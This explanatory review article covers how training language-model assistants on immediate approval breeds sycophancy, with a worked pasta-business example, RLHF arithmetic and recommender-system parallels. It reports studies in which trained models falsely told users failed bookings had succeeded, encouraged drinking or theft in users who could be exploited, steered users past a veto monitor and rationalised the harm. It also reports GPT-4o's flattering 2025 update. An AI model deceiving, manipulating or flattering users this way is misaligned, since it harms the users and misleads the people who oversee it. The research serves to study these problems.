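# Short-term agreement and long-term alignment in interactive language-model agents

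## What agreement, approval and long-term alignment mean

A language-model assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers people in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks for them. People use these assistants for computer code and tax questions, but also for quarrels with partners, health worries and business plans, and many return to the same matter for weeks. Alignment means making such a system act as the people who build and use it want. Much of the training for this is based on whether people like individual answers. An assistant can give answers its user likes every day for a month and still leave that user worse off.

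To build an assistant, developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. At this stage the model writes well but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully, so developers train it further. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two candidate answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Training requires more answers than people can rate, so engineers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a question by predicting how much people would prefer it. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

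This loop does not record what anyone did with the answer. A rater who prefers an optimistic assessment of a business plan submits that rating long before the business opens, so the rating can't reflect how the business does.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now often supplement RLHF with synthetic examples, which they generate from written specifications of how a model should behave. Human feedback is still central, though, and most human-feedback datasets record short-term preferences.

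### Agreement, approval, cooperation and sycophancy

Agreement means that the assistant endorses the user's claim, plan or view of a situation. Approval is a user's or rater's immediate favourable judgement of a response, such as a thumbs-up. Cooperation is doing what the user asks. An assistant can cooperate without agreeing, for instance by turning a business plan into slides and remarking that the sales forecast looks too high. In the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) complain that developers commonly equate helpfulness with following the prompt, which makes every assistant compliant by default.

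Sycophancy is agreement or praise that follows the user's wishes where the evidence or the user's interests call for something else. The idea has had a time element from early on. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a 2021 description by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which sycophants do anything to make you "short-term happy", or to satisfy the letter of your instructions, regardless of the later consequences. The word fits machines imperfectly, because an assistant, unlike a human flatterer, has no promotion or favour to gain. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces an assistant's flattery to training data, training objectives and design choices. It also distinguishes sycophancy about facts, judgements and feelings.

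Suppose a woman wants to sell fresh pasta by subscription, and discusses the plan with an assistant ten times over ten weeks. Winning a customer costs her 40 euros in advertising and discounts, and each customer brings in 10 euros a month after other costs. Her plan assumes that customers stay for a year, which would earn her 120 − 40 = 80 euros on each. In her own trial they stayed for three months, which would lose her 10 euros on each, and more advertising would increase the loss. She is right, however, that bicycles will deliver more cheaply than a van in her crowded district.

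| | She is right: bicycles are cheaper | She is wrong: customers stay a year |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant agrees** | Genuine agreement. She keeps a sound idea and probably likes the answer. | Sycophantic agreement, if her wishes produced it. She probably likes the answer, and loses money. |
| **The assistant disagrees** | Mistaken correction. She may drop a sound idea. | Useful correction. She may dislike the answer, and can still fix the plan. |

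*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a subtraction problem to distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although it would otherwise have answered 6, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user believes the answer is 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. If the model would have answered incorrectly even without knowing the user's belief, it has made an ordinary error.

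Her thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between the two cells in which the assistant agrees with her. She would not have put the forecast in the plan if she knew it was wrong, so she has the same reason to be pleased in both. Counting how often the assistant agrees is no better as a measure, because an assistant that opposed her on everything would also talk her out of the bicycles.

Sycophancy is harder to identify in real conversations than in arithmetic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that definitions of sycophancy vary and that its border with personalisation (fitting answers to a particular user) is unclear. The most usable rule so far comes from *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026), which sets three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief or a challenge to an earlier answer.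 The response must move towards that cue. The move must also damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed correction or building on an unexamined premise.

The rule works well for her sixth visit. If she brings a new trial in which customers stayed ten months and the assistant drops its objection, it has updated on evidence. Giving way when she brings only more confidence is sycophancy. Expressing sympathy for how hard she has worked doesn't count as either. However, Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, and to apply its third condition, an annotator must still decide what a good answer would have contained. Two competent annotators could disagree about that for a business plan.

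### Three horizons and three standards

A horizon is how far ahead someone looks when judging the consequences of a response. Over one turn, they judge whether the reply about the forecast is a good one. Over a conversation, they judge whether the user ends the conversation knowing where her plan is weak. Over weeks of use, they consider whether she has signed a lease, spent her savings or stopped consulting her accountant.

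Replies that are each acceptable can still serve a user badly as a series. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fair thing to say once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Tests that score each turn separately cannot detect this. Analysing whole conversations can also miss it when the requests are spread over several conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but each in isolation, so they could not follow a person from one conversation to the next.

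Researchers who measure alignment over a longer horizon use three different standards. The first is the outcome, such as whether the user's business made money. The second is whether the user later thinks the advice was good. The third is the user's later condition, including her skills, beliefs and relationships. All three improve on a thumbs-up rating, but they can conflict with one another.

A good outcome may still leave the user in a worse condition. Suppose the assistant rebuilds her cash-flow table every week, and after a year the business is thriving but she cannot read a cash-flow table. Researchers disagree about whether she has lost anything. Sharma and colleagues would not count a lost skill as a harm in itself. They compare it to navigating by the stars, which a person can safely forget once they have GPS. The loss matters to them only if the skill was integral to seeing the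 world accurately or acting on one's values. Other researchers count the erosion of expertise as a harm even when the work gets done faster.

Users' later judgement has a worse problem, because it depends on beliefs the assistant helped to form. Among the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. These users frequently regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). In about 50 others, users adopted conspiracy theories or similar distortions that the assistant had validated, and some ended relationships or lost money over them. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Both patterns were very rare. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of an adopted false belief received a thumbs-up more often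 than average, while those with signs of a regretted action received one much less often. Asking users whether they regret the advice would therefore reveal many of the problems with drafted messages but miss most of the cases involving conspiracy theories.

It is also unclear whose judgement should count when a person changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant, which its developers trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content, which her earlier self might have found horrifying. They also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate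 him to become one, but he will be averse to the life once he lives it. By their later selves' judgement, the assistant did well by Alice and would do badly by Derek if it motivated him, while their earlier selves would judge both cases the opposite way.

Describing an assistant as "aligned over the long term" is incomplete without specifying the time period and the standard used to judge it. For example, after six months an assistant might have improved its users' finances but harmed their friendships.

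### The alignment-myopia argument

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, states the worry most broadly. It argues that current training relies on a rarely stated assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. The paper calls the resulting narrowness alignment myopia. Ratings and pairwise choices capture relief, speed and confidence, because users feel those immediately, but they don't capture slower effects.

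They sort the slower effects into four facets of well-being:

- **Cognitive capacity.** Handing work to an assistant saves effort now, and without practice, recall, critical thinking and professional judgement may weaken. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise.
- **Social health.** An assistant can give company, or let someone rehearse a difficult conversation. It also affirms people without asking anything back, which leaves them less practice at compromise and can make them less willing to repair a quarrel.
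- **Affective well-being.** Comfort arrives at any hour. Over time a user may come to depend on it and tolerate disagreement or delayed reassurance less well.
- **Identity and agency.** People can try out ideas about themselves without being judged, and may gradually trust their own intuition less.

The paper is a perspective that argues from existing studies and reports no new experiment. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that its evidence for the harms is mixed. For example, AI companions appear to improve the well-being of people who already have a moderate social network. The researchers also say that the behaviours that current training rewards are not the only causes of these risks, and that outcomes over months are hard to attribute to a model because so much else happens in a person's life.

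Some direct evidence suggests that heavy use of an assistant can harm people. The claim that short-horizon training increases this harm is plausible, but it is an inference and has much weaker support. Some of the harms on the list would also remain if assistants never flattered users. When the assistant builds a cash-flow table for our pasta seller, her bookkeeping skills can weaken whether the table is correct or flattering.

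Anderson and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for summarising, coding and looking things up, where the user can usually judge the result straight away, but they object to using it for personal guidance. They blame commercial incentives as well as training, and they take OpenAI's 2025 rollback of an over-flattering GPT-4o update as a sign that the problem is not rare. Neither group wants to abolish short-term preferences, and both recognise that overruling them invites the charge of paternalism.

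### How recommender systems met the same problem

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next, showed this divergence years before chatbots did. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) gives the company's account. YouTube's engineers first treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. By 2011 they had noticed that a viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights would click on one misleading title after another, and each click counted as a success. In 2012 they added watch time to the ranking, and views immediately fell 20 percent. Watch time was also an unreliable measure, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret. So the engineers began to survey viewers, counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who had not answered.

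That last step closely resembles a reward model, and it has a familiar limitation in that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, the company therefore overrides the satisfaction signals with assessments by human evaluators who follow published guidelines.

Other platforms tried measuring effects over a longer period. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what staff from seven large platforms and outside academics knew about this. It separates engagement, an action on one item such as a click or a like, from retention, a person's continuing choice to use the platform. Measuring for longer did change decisions. Facebook once removed several quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and advertising farms, from the ranking for a random group of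 users. After a month the group saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else.

Retention is the better guide of the two, because a platform that looked only a month ahead would have kept the clickbait. But retention only measures whether people come back, and they may do so out of habit or because their problem remains unsolved, as well as because something helped. The pasta seller's ten visits in ten weeks would count as excellent retention. Denton and colleagues argue that systems built around retention often fail to address addiction and echo chambers, and sometimes make them worse. There is little direct evidence on well-being either way, since the workshop found that changes to ranking seldom shift satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues,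 2022) lists optimisation for long-term outcomes among the field's open problems.

Asking people what they want helps, up to a point. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter and found that users did not prefer the political tweets chosen by its engagement ranking. Re-ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan material, but it also risked showing people more of what they already believed. A few researchers have begun to measure the user's loss directly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what a person lost by following a recommendation, whereas the usual definition counts what the platform lost by making a poor one.

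## How training on immediate approval teaches a model to agree

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the pasta seller's question about her forecast, one that agrees with the forecast and one that corrects it. RLHF uses many such choices to learn how to score answers, then trains the model to give answers that score highly. This second step can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one.

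### From a choice to a habit

A rater's choice records which answer won but not by how much, and a reward model has to give every answer a number. Developers usually bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

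P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. Inverting the formula converts a percentage into a lead: r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

As an invented example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55 times in 100. The agreeing answer then gets a lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Someone reading through the data would hardly notice such a small preference.

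Next, the developer trains the assistant against these scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step mathematically. In the standard formulation, training looks for the behaviour with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training penalises this distance to keep the assistant close to the starting model. A larger β gives reward more weight relative to the penalty. (Many papers attach β to the penalty instead, so that a larger β means weaker optimisation.) The problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability under the starting model is multiplied by exp(β × reward) and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

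With only two kinds of answer, this multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45) to the power β. If the starting model agrees with the forecast 30 percent of the time, the results are:

| β | Odds of agreement multiply by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no optimisation) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 20 | 55 | 96% |

The raters favoured agreement by only 55 to 45, yet the assistant ends up agreeing nearly every time. Agreeing scores 0.2 higher on every answer, so stronger optimisation makes the assistant agree more often. The procedure isn't designed to reproduce the raters' split.

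The same arithmetic can also reduce agreement. If 55 raters in 100 had chosen the correction, optimising at β = 10 would have cut agreement from 30 percent to 5. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the original raters, a model that started out agreeing with the forecast only 1 percent of the time would reach just 7 percent at β = 10, because it had so little agreement to multiply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is confident of the right answer, whatever the user believes, is largely immune to this increase.

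Real answers vary in quality, which makes it harder to predict whether optimisation will increase or reduce agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections by 55 to 45 but loses 95 to 5 to the tenth, which is superb. Agreement is favoured against most corrections, but its average lead in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.9, or about −0.11, so mild optimisation would reduce it. The effect of strong optimisation depends even more on the few highest-scoring answers of each kind.

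Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the assistant, by sampling several answers and returning the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling. Only the ranking matters, so even a small difference in score can decide which answer is returned. If an assistant agrees 30 percent of the time and every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, best-of-8 sampling would return an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the eight agrees, which happens 94 percent of the time.

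Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement over correction. They took factual questions in which the user states a false belief, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

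### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that real raters lean towards agreement, which the formula does not establish. The team used 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers hired by the AI company Anthropic picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and the team fitted a regression to see which features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, which is close to the invented 55–45 split. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked.

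A second experiment used 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer beat it almost half the time. Crowdworkers, who did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

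Their optimisation results are more mixed than people citing the paper sometimes suggest. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, including giving warmer feedback on work the user liked. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling instead, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

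Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreeable answers varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, graded answers in three datasets for how far they validated the user, and checked whether the user's claim deserved it. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries, the difference was only 1.5 points. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

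Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, agreement had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. A developer's choice of raters and instructions can therefore determine whether the reward favors agreement.

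These numbers are small, but a small number was enough in the worked example. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 59 percent of pairs in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. Some of that preference reflects better answers rather than flattery. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model can learn a general link between agreement and reward from data in which many users are right. Raters are right to approve when the assistant endorses the pasta seller's bicycles, but a reward model fitted to their choices may still score agreement with her forecast too highly.

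Replacing human raters with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested rubrics that stress qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They searched for 20 values likely to make the automated judge favour sycophancy, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting scores. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when trained with rubrics that played down the same values. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The effect is modest for a search designed to find it, but it shows that a rubric stressing kind qualities can reward sycophancy.

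### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Users' ratings appeal to developers because they are free, arrive constantly, and come from the person the answer is about. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training on such ratings could go wrong, using simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from that year.

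A thumbs-up applies to a single response, so there is no pair to compare. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. In each round the model talked to simulated users, played by another language model that also scored its replies. The researchers kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations, trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and started again with the updated model. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. They built four environments where they expected trouble:

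| Environment | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking flights, hotels, restaurants or events | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To report a success, change the subject or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky activity | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
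| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved acceptably almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In the booking environment, the software returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. A traveller would find out at the airport that it had not, long after rating the conversation positively, which is why some researchers propose collecting ratings in hindsight.

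These first runs assumed that every simulated user would reward bad behaviour. That is reasonable for the booking, since nobody could see the error, but most people seeking help with a drinking problem do not want encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy environment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement positively, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others rated sensibly, and their notes suggested independence. With only 2 percent of users gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while answering the rest appropriately. The model could also identify gameable users from other background cues, so the result did not depend on notes that hinted at gullibility.

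Feedback from the sensible majority doesn't override feedback from the rest, probably because the formula for optimisation reweights answers separately for each prompt, and a user's background is part of the prompt. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it earns the most reward by treating them differently. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are less exposed to this, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It may have a lot of information about a user.

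The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy environment barely fell, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data. The model's scores on safety benchmarks did improve, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoing often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking environment, vetoing stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, a kind of steering the veto model had trouble recognising. In the therapy and political environments,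 the veto model caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the trained model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that had passed.

Existing tests missed much of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on the sycophancy benchmarks of Sharma and colleagues or on a toxicity benchmark, and when 2 percent of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Letting a trained model write out private reasoning before replying was no safeguard either. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the researchers had never trained it on such reasoning.

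Williams and colleagues had no human users, and they admit that parts of their environments are unrealistic. They chose situations in which gaming the feedback would be rewarded, so we cannot use their results to estimate how often a commercial assistant would behave like this. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. The targeting result also weakens the objection that the environments are unrealistic, since it requires only a few users who reward bad advice.

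### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal to the training of ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

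In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail in a second post on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

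Mixing signals can unintentionally reverse a tilt in this way. Suppose the main signal favours correcting the user by 0.3 points and the thumbs signal favours agreeing by 0.5 (again, invented numbers). With weights of 80 and 20 percent, correction leads by 0.14. With equal weights, agreement leads by 0.10. For the model that began by agreeing 30 percent of the time, optimisation at β = 10 would lower agreement to about 10 percent under the first weighting and raise it to about 54 percent under the second.

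OpenAI called its account an early assessment. Neither post reports a training run with the thumbs signal removed, so we don't know how much of the change the signal caused. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standing test sets, including those for behaviour, and users who received it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and none of the tests before release measured it, although OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and was researching related problems. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI shipped the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

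The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests would probably do well on it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage, and on Monday it began withdrawing the whole update. About 24 hours later, users were back on an earlier version of GPT-4o.

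OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI also said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would measure satisfaction over a longer period but still rely on the user's judgement, so it would do little for someone who remains satisfied with a false belief.

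### Do users reward agreement?

The explanation so far assumes that people rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them. Some experiments support this, including work by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* on advice about personal conflicts, but it may not hold for every task or degree of sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this by comparing four versions of one assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*.

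All four versions used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy first, point out mistakes, and hold its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version affirmed the user first, then gently raised any concerns, and the "hard-sycophantic" version never told users they were wrong. The baseline received no extra instructions.

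The four versions behaved largely as intended on benchmarks. In one set of questions about language-technology research, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for the baseline and 89.5 percent for the hard-sycophantic version. A neutral score would be 50 percent. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the assistant to accept a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9 percent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline, 44.7 percent for the soft-sycophantic version and 8.7 percent for the hard-sycophantic version. All four scored between 53 and 55 percent on general-knowledge questions without such pressure, so the instructions hadn't made the model less knowledgeable.

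Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with a randomly assigned version of the assistant: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the assistant after each conversation. Another 198 people each wrote two complaint emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback.

In the policy conversations, people rated the objective version lower. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, compared with the baseline's 4.26. All of these differences were statistically significant, and they cast doubt on using trust ratings to measure reliability.

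Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not detectably raise approval. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly above the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline was already quite sycophantic and highly rated, so ratings may have had little room to rise. Each version also had only about 50 raters, so the study could easily have missed a preference as slight as 55 to 45, which optimisation could still amplify.

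The ratings were also a poor measure of what people got out of the conversations. Participants changed their opinion in about 37 percent of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. They became less confident in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent of those with the baseline, although the overall evidence for an effect on falling confidence became borderline after correction for multiple tests. In the writing study, people using the objective version added more words to their drafts than those using the soft-sycophantic one, but an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks were short and easy, so good criticism had little chance to make a difference.

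Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the assistant's manner. They told the objective version to be direct and respectful, but also to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while they told the sycophantic versions to be warm. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the study does not show anyone choosing a wrong answer over a right one. Testing an assistant that corrected people firmly but warmly would help separate the two explanations. If its ratings matched the baseline's, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing much approval. If its ratings stayed low, training on approval would still penalise useful corrections, however tactfully phrased.

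## Why a rating at the end of a conversation misjudges what follows

When the pasta seller rates a conversation about her forecast, she has no customers yet, so she can only rate the advice by what she expects. If the assistant endorsed the forecast, she expects to earn 80 euros on each customer. If it corrected her, she expects to lose 10 euros on each, so she drops the plan and earns nothing. When she rates the endorsement, it looks 80 euros per customer better than the correction, but it will leave her 10 euros per customer worse off. She can make this mistake even if she is careful and immune to flattery, because she is judging the advice by beliefs she got from it.

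*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem and proposes a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome of the advice before they judge it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In their model, a user talks to an assistant and then acts. The user's utility counts only what happens after the conversation:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

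Each r measures how good one step turns out to be for the user, given what she wants. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. N is the number of future steps in the sum. A pleasant conversation adds nothing to U unless it leads to something good afterwards.

What happens next depends on the state of the world when the conversation ends, s, and on the user's state of mind, z. For the pasta seller, s includes how long customers really stay, and z includes how long she now believes they stay and what she plans to do about it. Write EU(s, z) for the utility to expect from a given combination. There are then two ways to value a conversation:

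- **Foresight value:** the average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the user considers likely, given z.
- **Hindsight value:** the average of EU(s, z) over the states s that a separate world model predicts.

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen. It can be another language model, as long as its predictions do not depend on what the assistant told the user. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of its prompt.

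The user's state of mind affects the foresight value in two ways, because it determines what she will do and includes the beliefs about the world that she uses to judge the result. An assistant can raise the foresight value honestly, by getting her to do something wiser, or by making the world look better than it is. Only the first raises the hindsight value, because nothing the assistant tells her can change the world model's predictions.

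Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments use a simple measure of utility. Buying a product that lacks the feature the user needs scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three models:

| Choice | Has 8K? | Utility |
|---|---|---|
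| Buy A for 500 | No | −1 |
| Buy nothing | – | 0 |
| Buy C for 1,000 | Yes | 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 |
| Buy B for 800 | Yes | 800 / 800 = 1 |

Now suppose B and C are sold out. The user cannot see A's resolution, so she asks the assistant. Let p be the probability she assigns, after the answer, to A having 8K. She expects a score of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so her expected score from buying A is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. She buys if that is above zero.

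| How sure she is that A has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | Buys A | 0.2 | −1 |
| 80% | Buys A | 0.6 | −1 |
| 100% | Buys A | 1 | −1 |

Once she is more than half convinced that A has 8K, any further confidence raises the foresight value, so a model rewarded on foresight does best by assuring her that it does. If the world model has the right specifications, the hindsight value of buying A is −1 however confident she is, and the assistant therefore does best by telling her the truth so that she leaves.

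With B and C back in stock, this measure no longer favours the lie. It compares each price with that of the cheapest television the user believes suitable, so a user who fully believes that A has 8K expects a score of 1 from A, and a correctly informed user expects a score of 1 from B. But people don't rate shop assistants on this scale. An ordinary satisfaction rating can still reward the lie, because most shoppers would rather hear that an 8K television costs 500 than 800.

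A user's mistaken beliefs can lower a rating as well as raise it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant suggested a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which replied that the problem was overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data. The participant still doubted this explanation at the end and rated the chatbot's reliability as low.

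### Training on simulated outcomes

A developer could wait until people had lived with the results of the advice before asking them to rate it. A 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* stressed the benefit of delaying feedback in this way. But waiting is slow, and it means giving real people advice that may harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the whole process. A simulated user consults the assistant and makes a decision, a world model supplies the outcome, and a simulated rater then rates the service. The rest of the training works as in RLHF.

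The experiments covered three settings: shopping for products, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each conversation was about three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full descriptions, although some features were marked as unspecified. The user could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the rater and the world model. For each setting, it chose the more satisfactory conversation in each pair, producing 10,000 training examples. In the standard RLHF condition, the rater based its choice on the conversations alone. In the main hindsight condition, which the paper calls partial hindsight, the rater also received the outcome of the chosen option.

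These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
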